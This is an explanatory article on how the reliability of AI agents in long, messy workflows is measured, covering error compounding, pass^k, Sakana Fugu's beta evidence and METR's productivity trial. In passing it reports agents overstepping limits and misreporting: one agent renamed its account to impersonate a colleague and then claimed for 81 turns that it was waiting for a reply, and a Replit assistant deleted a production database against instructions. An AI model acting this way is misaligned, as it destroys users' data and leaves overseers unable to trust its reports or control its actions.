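# How reliable AI agents are in long, messy workflows, and how this is measured

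## What reliability means for an agent on a long task

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by prediction) that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. Language models first became familiar as chatbots that answer one message at a time. People now also give them work that takes hours and many steps that depend on earlier ones, such as analysing a company's data or assessing a network's security, often with little supervision. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of this change, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that evaluation has shifted too, from judging the quality of an answer to checking whether the system reached the intended final state.

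An agent's capability is what it can do at least sometimes, or on average. Its reliability is how consistently it can do the same thing again, how well it handles small changes, how predictable its failures are, and how limited their damage is. Evidence about either varies widely in quality. In a controlled benchmark, researchers run a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions, score them by a stated rule and count every attempt. A user report is one person's account of how well a system worked, with no measured outcome to check it against.

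### One run, step by step

For example, a manager at a retailer might point an agent to a folder and ask for a short memo explaining why refunds rose in the spring. The folder holds a table of orders, a table of refunds, a note on what the columns mean, and a summary from the finance department. The agent lists the files, reads a few rows of each, writes code that joins the two tables, looks at the totals, draws a chart, writes the memo and stops.

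The model chooses these actions, such as opening a file, but needs a harness to carry them out. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context, memory and stopping rules. A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to end. A run's trajectory is the full, ordered record of its actions and observations.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, treats the agent and the harness as separate, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. The difference matters less for measurement because, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test always runs the two together. A reliability figure therefore describes a particular model in a particular harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the harness is often what limits how long a task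 an agent can finish, but they acknowledge that the literature lacks a controlled comparison showing how much the model and the harness each contribute.

Anthropic also distinguishes the outcome of a run from what the agent says about it. An agent may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Long, and messy

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions. A task can have a long horizon even if the harness keeps summarising the history to fit a small context window.

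The number of steps alone can be misleading, though. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to message a colleague named Alex Turner to ask where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Errors also inflate the count, since a task that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and retrying. Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long when its outcome depends on keeping state, respecting dependencies or recovering across many interactions. By this definition, the refund memo is a long task even at fifteen steps, because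 any error in the join carries over into both the chart and the text.

Messiness is a separate matter. The manager has not said whether "why" means which products, which customers or which policy change. The finance summary may not match the raw tables, and the note on the columns may be out of date. Tools may fail or return nothing. There is also no answer key for checking the memo automatically.

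Benchmark designers usually have to remove much of the ambiguity in a task before they can score it. For *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents with simulated customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state of the database could count as correct. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for leftover ambiguity. Having a single correct outcome makes scoring fast and objective, but the scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle an unclear request.

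To finish long, messy work with no human stepping in, an agent has to do all of these things, most of them repeatedly:

- choose a next step that serves the goal and stays within scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person who set the task has authorised;
- read the result of that step correctly, including an error message or an empty file;
- notice when a result contradicts something it has already accepted;
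- revise the plan in response, which may mean more than changing the next action;
- preserve correct state, so that a corrected table or an early constraint is still in use fifty steps later;
- verify the outcome against the files, database or service concerned, rather than against its own summary;
- stop when the work is done, or ask for help when it cannot finish.

The agent that renamed its account failed on nearly every item in the list. An intervention is any correction, hint or restart from a person during a run. Interventions can hide a failure on any item, so a success rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how much help the agent had.

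An agent that stops safely without finishing the task deserves some credit in scoring. Wang and colleagues distinguish plain completion, where the final state meets the goal, from policy-compliant completion, where the agent was also authorised to take every action and broke nothing that had to stay intact. They add safe termination, where the agent abstains or hands the problem to a person under rules set in advance. A pass/fail completion score counts safe termination as a failure, the same as a confidently wrong memo.

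### Fault, error, failure

Suppose the note on the columns was written when the orders table had one row per order, but the table now has one row per item. The agent relies on the note, joins the tables, and counts the refund on a three-item order three times. Its total is twice the figure in the finance summary.

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from the engineering of dependable computers to describe this kind of sequence. A fault is the cause of a deviation, here the outdated note. An error is the deviation itself, in the state of the agent or its environment, here the inflated table and the agent's belief in it. A failure is the resulting breach of what the task required, which here happens only if the agent delivers a memo based on the wrong total. Before then, the agent can still recover by detecting the error, removing its effects and returning to productive work. If it compares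 its total with the finance summary, finds the duplicated rows and rebuilds the table, there has been an error but no failure. Some breaches leave no chance to recover, such as sending the customer list to an outsider, which is a failure however good the memo is.

### The arithmetic of length

Recovering from errors matters so much on long tasks because even a low error rate per step makes a flawless run unlikely. Suppose a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting all N steps right is then p^N. With a 1% error rate per step, the agent gets 100 steps right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability drops below one half at step 69.

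If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those errors before they affect anything later, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The chance of finishing 100 steps with no lasting errors is then 0.999^100, or about 90%.

| Steps | 1% error rate, no repair | 1% error rate, 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
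| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Solving the formula for the number of steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s gives roughly ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the agent's accuracy on each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this result by assuming that step accuracy is independent and constant, and that no error is ever corrected. The paper credits similar assumptions to a 2023 slide deck by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a short test, but it increases the length of task that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

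The required success rate matters just as much. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and must complete the whole task nine times in ten, it can manage only ten steps. A time horizon also depends on the required rate, because it is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of work one could hand over without checking.

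Chen and colleagues call independent compounding, the assumption behind p^N, a "useful null model", which seems about right, but agents can succeed more or less often than it predicts. One error may make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately dull task in which the model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, receives one word per turn, and has to keep a running sum. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best openly available model in that comparison completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100.

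Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even with a history full of wrong answers, so the finding may apply mainly to one kind of model rather than to agents in general. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success at running sums is necessary for long real-world work but far from sufficient.

Dependence between errors can also help. If nine runs in ten contain no errors and the tenth goes wrong at one step in ten, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Errors cluster somewhat like this in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The paper reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely escaped.

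The repair column of the table also assumes that repair happens immediately or not at all. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which errors can linger. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and some chance r of recovering. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure if r is zero, compared with about 60% if r is 25%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that an agent can be slow to notice an error and still recover, provided it notices before the damage becomes permanent.

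### Counting successes over repeated runs

A language model's results vary from run to run, so a single success may be luck. Pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions automatically and keep the one that works. For a refund memo that somebody will act on every month, pass^k is closer to what matters. Many well-known benchmarks report neither pass@k nor pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects, scores one attempt per problem and so cannot show how much the results vary.

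Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k and a way to estimate it. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With five runs and three successes, there are C(5,2) = 10 possible pairs of runs, and C(3,2) = 3 of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). One of the ten pairs contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Pass@1 is 3/5. Squaring that would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high because squaring a noisy estimate overshoots on average. As Wang and colleagues note, these estimates assume that earlier runs leave the environment unchanged for later ones, which fails if, for example, the first run overwrites the orders table and so changes the task for the second.

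For a whole benchmark, Yao and colleagues compute the estimate for each task and then average. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. If two agents both average 50%, one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%. The results in *τ-bench* lie between these extremes. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. The drop is a sign of inconsistency, but if every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been fairly dependable on a good many tasks.

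Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, criticise average success rates mainly because they don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or unpredictably. If it fails on a fixed and recognisable set of tasks, people can keep those for themselves and delegate the rest. If it has the same average success rate but fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything.

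A success rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. That counts as one failed task, the same as a memo with a missing chart. Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to score the severity of failures separately, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They borrow the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how often a component fails separately from the consequences of its failure. In those industries, a part that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

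## What user reports from the Sakana Fugu beta can show

In June 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released Fugu, a language model trained to delegate work to other language models. The release announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, includes a table of benchmark scores. But for its claim that Fugu's value shows most clearly in "long, messy, real-world workflows", the company relied on the experiences of close to 500 people who had used the system in a beta programme before general release.

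### How Fugu delegates

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of its system. At each turn, the basic version, Fugu, reads the task and the history so far, scores every available model, and passes the turn to one of them. It writes none of the answer itself. Sakana AI first ran each model several times on a large set of questions with known answers, averaged the results, and trained Fugu to favour models in line with those averages. It then refined Fugu on whole coding tasks, repeatedly generating slightly altered copies and building the next one from those that completed the most tasks.

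Fugu Ultra is slower and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step consists of a subtask in plain language, the model assigned to it, and the earlier results that model may see. Within one plan, the models cannot otherwise see each other's actions. According to Sakana AI, without this isolation the first model to act sets the path for all the others. The pool of models included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

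This might plausibly help on long tasks because a second model may catch an error that the first missed. In one run on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and seemed to confirm that it was reachable. Opus 4.8 then checked the work and found that the confirmation had come from a leftover process. GPT-5.5 used that finding to complete the job. However, Sakana AI picked this run to illustrate a successful strategy and does not report how often such checks catch errors or add new ones.

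The training rewarded both versions for completing tasks or reaching correct answers. The reward had no separate term for staying within scope.

### Data science, code review and security

Three claims from the beta are relevant to long tasks. Sakana AI does not say, for any of them, how many attempts users made or how it chose which users to quote.

Sakana AI calls automated data science one of the clearest signals. In the English announcement, "early users" ran Fugu in an almost fully automated research mode and saw "meaningful progress with little to no human intervention". The Japanese version refers to あるユーザー, most naturally "a certain user", so the claim may rest on one person's project. The phrase could mean several people, because Japanese nouns usually don't mark the plural, but a writer who meant several would normally have made that clear. The Japanese version also reports only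 that the user carried out data analysis almost automatically.

Sakana AI does not, in either language, define progress, name a comparison system or say how many interventions "little to no" means. A measured outcome may well have existed, because early users relied on Fugu Ultra for Kaggle competitions, according to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*. The organisers of these online data-science contests score entries on data that the entrants cannot see. A final rank in one of them, reported with the number of attempts, would have been much better evidence.

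The closest measured result comes from Sakana AI's own experiment, in which agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. Each system made three runs of 123 experiments, and each run took about 14 hours. The score measures how well the small model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Sakana AI reports an average of 0.9774 for Fugu Ultra and 0.9781 for the best single model. The gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of either system (0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the single model), so three runs can't establish which is better. Fugu Ultra's results also varied more between runs than those of two of the three single models, although Sakana AI concludes that it improved consistency.

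The code-review claim comes from a software engineer, who called Fugu Ultra "significantly better than GPT-5.5" and said that it surfaced more than twenty issues where other tools flag about three. (The Japanese version of the quotation omits GPT-5.5 and puts both counts in the past tense, so it reads like an account of a single occasion.)

To compare a tool that flags twenty issues with one that flags three, we need to know what share of the flagged issues are real and what share of the real bugs each tool flags. Suppose a piece of code contains five bugs. One tool flags three issues, all of them real, and another flags twenty, of which four are real. The second tool has found one more bug, but somebody has to investigate sixteen false alarms, which takes more than two and a half hours at ten minutes each. If the code had contained eighteen bugs and the second tool had found them all, it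 would obviously be the better reviewer. The engineer says that Fugu finds bugs that others miss, and so presumably confirmed some of them, but the quotation gives neither share.

Fugu Ultra can call GPT-5.5, so the engineer was comparing GPT-5.5 alone with a system that can use GPT-5.5 and have another model check its work. A buyer might want that comparison, but would also want to know the extra time and cost.

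The third claim comes from a security engineer, who reported that Fugu carried out a full security assessment from one instruction. According to the engineer, it mapped the target, tested for common website vulnerabilities, reviewed how users log in, and wrote a report with evidence and steps for retesting, all while "staying inside scope and avoiding destructive actions". This is the most specific of the three accounts, and the engineer is qualified to judge. But checking that Fugu stayed in scope would require a log of every request it sent, and checking that the assessment was complete would require a list of the vulnerabilities present, and the engineer mentions neither in the quotation.

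One clean run is also weak evidence about rare violations, which matters because agents in controlled tests sometimes leave their scope. If an agent did so in one run out of ten, about nine out of ten engineers who each ran it once would see a clean run. It takes about 300 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

In July Sakana AI released Fugu-Cyber, a version for security work, and described it more cautiously. *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* gives success rates of 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can verify real vulnerabilities in large codebases, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests whether it can turn reports about attackers into working detection rules. In the same post, the company warned that models deployed on their own "will inevitably generate false positives". It wants specialised agents and people to confirm that a suspected vulnerability would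 trigger in the live environment before anyone proposes a patch.

Neither benchmark score measures the false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't use them to work out how much checking this would involve. Sakana AI has a commercial reason to stress the need for checking, because one of its teams builds such checking workflows for large companies. The warning still seems right, and it applies equally to the twenty issues in the code review. It is also a reason not to treat the June quotation as evidence that an agent can assess security unsupervised.

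### Three quotations from nearly 500 users

The announcement contains three quotations. Two are the ones about code review and security, and the third is from an executive who was impressed that Fugu kept a stable persona over long sessions. Suppose 500 users each tried one task, and everyone who succeeded wrote something favourable. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least three is one minus the combined chance of zero, one or two. The table compares this chance with what would happen if Sakana AI had picked three users at random before knowing their results.

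| True success rate | Expected successes among 500 | Chance of at least three successes | Chance that three users picked at random all succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 88% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 50 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 250 | over 99.99% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 450 | over 99.99% | 73% |

With 500 users to choose from, the company could almost certainly find three success stories whether the agent succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. The quotations therefore give readers almost no reason to favor one rate over the other. If the same three quotations had come from users picked at random, they would have been about 700 times as likely under the higher rate. How much the quotations reveal about the agent's success rate depends on how the company selected them, even if the wording is identical.

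In some ways, the example overstates how much the quotations show. Beta users presumably tried more than one task each, which makes success stories even easier to find. Some may also have been satisfied with results that were wrong. The testers were also volunteers. In an April post, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI invited researchers and engineers to apply, particularly those already using such models in coding assistants or their own projects. They may be better than most people at choosing suitable tasks and rescuing a run that goes wrong.

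None of this is evidence that Fugu is unreliable. The three quotations may be typical of what Sakana AI heard, and the company writes that it saw similar patterns across paper reproduction, code review, security analysis and patent searches. That summary presumably draws on many more reports than the company printed. But without counts, outsiders can't tell whether the quotations are typical or unusually favorable.

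The product page adds two more quotations, which have the same problem and others besides. One researcher reports that Fugu worked for nearly four hours on reproducing a paper, including the training and evaluation, but doesn't say whether the results matched the paper's. Another reports using Fugu to survey about 20 papers and several patents in a few hours, and says this would normally take three or four days. The three or four days is the user's estimate, as nobody did the same survey without Fugu, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, software developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

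Reports from people outside the beta were much more mixed. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected several in the days after the release. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow", with his usual coding tests taking 30 minutes. He also judged the results weaker than those of Fable, an Anthropic model outside Fugu's pool. Another user needed seven or eight rounds of fixes before a game would run. Code review drew more praise, but developers on the forum Hacker News rated it about level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 rather than "significantly better".

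One user had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same simple game. Fugu finished in 22 minutes for $7.32 and Opus in 79 minutes for $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's game. People who post such reports are also self-selected, and those with a bad experience may be more eager to post. Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* quoted Mollick's verdict along with an enthusiastic post from the investor Miles Deutscher, who called the launch "insane" and "mind-blowing" because of its design. The public reports therefore don't settle whether the beta quotations were typical, but they make that harder to assume.

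### The benchmark table

Benchmarks avoid the selection problem if the tester counts every task. The release table covers eleven benchmarks. Fugu Ultra beats all three single models on seven, ties on one and trails on three. The rows below, from Sakana AI's technical report, show that the comparison scores come from a mix of sources.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu Ultra | Best single model | Source of the single-model scores |
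|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software projects | 73.7 | 69.2 | The models' providers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 82.1 | 78.2 | Providers or a public leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Competitive programming | 90.8 | 88.4 | Sakana AI's own runs |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 50.0 | 49.8 | Providers or the testing firm Artificial Analysis |
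| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 58.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking | Customer service | 20.6 | 20.6 | The benchmark's leaderboard |
| MRCR v2 | Finding items in long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 | The models' providers |

According to the appendix to Sakana AI's technical report, the models' providers supplied all the single-model scores for only three of the eleven benchmarks. For the other eight, some or all of the scores came from leaderboards, other testing firms and Sakana AI itself. This contradicts the caption to the accompanying chart, where Sakana AI states that the providers reported every score except Fugu's own.

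The mixture matters because a score depends on the harness as well as the model. On SWE-bench Pro, Sakana AI ran Fugu in a deliberately minimal harness and compared it with figures that the providers had published. A footnote in the April call for testers gives an example of how such figures can differ. Sakana AI used Anthropic's score for an earlier Claude Opus, which Anthropic had obtained with a custom harness, because its own trials of that model kept timing out. A provider's custom harness probably raises its model's score, so the comparison may well understate Fugu's lead. Measuring by how much would require running both models in the same harness.

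Some of the leads are also tiny. The 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is five questions out of 2,500, which a second run could easily reverse, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. Only three of the eleven benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and τ³ Banking) have an agent act over many turns. The table is therefore decent evidence that delegation raises capability on a range of mostly short problems, but much weaker evidence about long, messy workflows.

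The τ³ Banking score is the closest thing to a reliability figure, but it is hard to interpret. Sakana AI labels it pass@4, which would mean that Fugu Ultra solved only 20.6% of the tasks even with four tries at each. But τ³ Banking belongs to the τ-bench family, for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, the share of tasks solved on all k tries. If Sakana AI meant pass^4, Fugu Ultra solved 20.6% of the tasks four times out of four, which is a much better result. A pass@1 score would have helped show which measure Sakana AI used.

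Sakana AI also compared the systems on its own applications, and says in its announcement that Fugu models "consistently outperform" the three single models there. For chess, one of these applications, it describes the four games in its technical report as "selected, illustrative games, not an aggregate or a win rate". In another test, each model had to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Fugu Ultra's program and one competitor's solved all 300 test cubes, while the other two competitors' programs crashed. Because each model wrote only one program, the 300 cubes amount to a single trial of how reliably it can write one.

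The scores and quotations also describe a system that kept changing. Fugu Ultra scored 54.2 on SWE-bench Pro in April and 73.7 in June, while the highest single-model score in Sakana AI's tables rose from 53.4 to 69.2. Sakana AI released version 1.1 in July, describing it as more capable at coding and agentic tasks (*Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*), and version 2 in September (*Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*, 2026). The quotations aren't labeled by version. Sakana AI also doesn't disclose which models Fugu calls on a given request, so a user who gets a bad result can't trace it to the model responsible.

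### Getting more out of a beta

A single accurate user report can show that a task is possible. If the security engineer's account is accurate, Fugu has completed at least one assessment of that kind from a single instruction. Users also try tasks that no benchmark includes. None of the eleven benchmarks in the release table measures whether an agent keeps a stable persona through long sessions, and Sakana AI might not have thought to test for it.

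A beta is most useful for finding failures, because a single failure as severe as Replit's deleted database is reason enough to change a product. In April, Sakana AI said it wanted to learn where Fugu "falls short". In its technical report, the company thanks early users for detailed bug reports, but it published none of them. Prospective users would have learned more about what to watch for from a list of the failures testers found, even without rates, than from another favourable quotation.

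The easiest way to estimate a success rate would be to draw 50 of the 500 testers at random, ask each about their most recent task, and publish all the answers. If about half had succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points either way, which is crude but easily enough to tell 10% from 90%. Testers who don't reply could bias the estimate, since they may have given up on the product.

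Logging runs is better than asking testers about them. Before a run starts, testers could write down what would count as success. The system could then record every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the version, the cost and each human intervention. Someone would still have to check the outcome against the files or the server.

Finding out whether delegation helps also requires a fair comparison. Fugu works through the same kind of interface as OpenAI's models, so users can connect it to their existing tools. With users' consent, Sakana AI could randomly assign each new task to Fugu Ultra or Opus 4.8 behind one connection. Random assignment would prevent users from giving the harder tasks to whichever system they trust more. With 250 tasks per system and about half succeeding, the difference between the two success rates would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points,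 so the comparison could detect a large advantage but not a small one.

Users might guess which system they're using from its speed, so people who don't know which system produced an output should judge it. For code review, engineers could take code with known bugs, combine both systems' flagged issues into one shuffled list, and mark each issue as real, trivial or false. They could also count the known bugs that neither system found. This would still measure only average performance. To measure reliability, Sakana AI would have to rerun a sample of the testers' tasks several times each, starting every run from a saved copy of the same files and keeping the system version fixed.

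## Developers' estimates against measured time in METR's trial

In a trial in early 2025, METR measured how long software developers' tasks took with and without AI tools and asked the developers to estimate the difference. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that the developers estimated AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when they had taken 19% longer with the tools.

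### How METR measured the effect

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use generative AI. Developers completed 136 tasks where they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and 110 where generative AI was forbidden. When they used AI, it was mostly Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

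METR's trial set the task list before randomly assigning the tasks. This avoids a problem with studies that count output, since AI can make code longer without getting more work done. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), for example, 82.3% of surveyed developers said AI tools had made them more productive, and logs showed AI users typing more characters each month. Because the logs measure volume, they don't confirm that developers got more work done.

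After each task, developers reported how long they had actively worked on it, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The measured result therefore also relies on self-reports, though simpler ones. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using recording lengths.

The main estimate comes from fitting the equation

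log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is unexplained variation. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for chance differences in difficulty. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106, and simply dividing the average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

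The table applies the trial's percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

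In its account of a follow-up experiment, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the original trial's measured slowdown of 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to zero, so the slowdown is not certain. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even if AI added only 2% to their time, their estimate of a 20% saving was 22 percentage points too favourable.

This finding is an average across developers. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed three-quarters of them, but each person did too few tasks for a precise individual figure. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant estimated that AI's effect on his own speed was between a very large slowdown and a 40% speed-up, and he may have been right.

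### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings. But they misjudged how AI would affect their time overall.

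Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, but mostly for the slowdown rather than for the failure to notice it. They found evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help;
- they already knew the code well, which left less for AI to add;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions;
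- the AI lacked undocumented knowledge that the developers had.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The researchers also found evidence against six explanations, including an unfamiliar code editor and cheating.

Becker and colleagues came closest to testing the developers' misjudgement when they asked whether developers were trading speed for ease. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they were getting something from it besides speed. Becker and colleagues consider this explanation unresolved.

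The other explanations are speculative, though some are plausible. In the screen recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, checking output, waiting and idling. Perhaps waiting doesn't feel like working, so people leave it out when they judge how long a task took. The participant quoted above admitted that he used to look at social media while a prompt ran and keep looking long after it had finished, though he did this less during the trial. People who commented on his post suggested that developers may judge their productivity by how they feel at the end of the day. Memory could also matter, since developers gave one number for the whole trial in the exit survey, and METR held some exit interviews about six weeks after the developer's last task.

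A later experiment gives the ease explanation some support. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a preregistered study of 1,237 people, participants expected AI to make simple mental tasks faster. AI didn't change how long the tasks took, but participants reported less effort. They accurately predicted how long they would take alone, and they didn't make the same mistake when imagining help from another person.

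A related paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), reports an expected saving of 55.7 seconds from using AI and an actual saving of 7.5 seconds. Participants who had already done a task with AI were more likely to believe that it was faster. However, these tasks took a minute or two, and the experiments measured errors in forecasts rather than recollections. They show that AI can reduce effort without saving time, but not that this misled METR's developers.

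### Errors in both directions

Developers don't always overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so their estimates can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, participants finished a self-contained programming task 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%.

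Developers can also judge correctly whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a small industrial test described in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers using an agent on the first day finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit, compared with 9 of 12 without it. They also rated the tasks as slightly harder with the agent. Developers easily notice when they run out of time, but a developer who spends 119 minutes on a task can't see that it would have taken 100 without AI.

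Even an accurate estimate of speed-up can mislead, because it can overstate how much more valuable someone's work has become. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of three times but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose somebody works a 40-hour week, with 36 hours on their usual work at their usual speed and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours without it. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so an estimated speed-up of 3.9 times would be accurate. But if the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

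The value figures may also be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the trial, reported lower gains than any other group in the survey.

Reviews of the wider literature find a similar gap. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that studies of coding assistants are more positive when they measure perceptions than when they use objective measures or statistical tests. This gap is harder to interpret than METR's because the studies usually also differ in their tools, tasks and participants. METR's trial collected both estimates and measured times from the same people on the same work, and METR knows of no other field experiment that has done so.

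### What carries over to agents

The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about software development in general. Becker and colleagues note that it is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. It is even weaker evidence about development in 2026, because newer models have replaced the ones in the trial several times over.

The trial also measured assisted work, in which developers could reject the AI's output, repair it or take over at any point. Its result therefore isn't a success rate for agents working alone. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often implement the core of a task on several of the same projects, but typically left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Work with these omissions fails a strict test of completion, though it may still save the developer time.

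The developers' records of how long they had worked agreed well with the recordings, but they misjudged how that compared with the time the work would have taken without AI. On this evidence, a Fugu tester's report of how long a run took is more reliable than an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Fugu. The trial didn't test whether developers also misjudge how often an AI's output is correct, which matters more for reliability.

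### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each one. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change in time.

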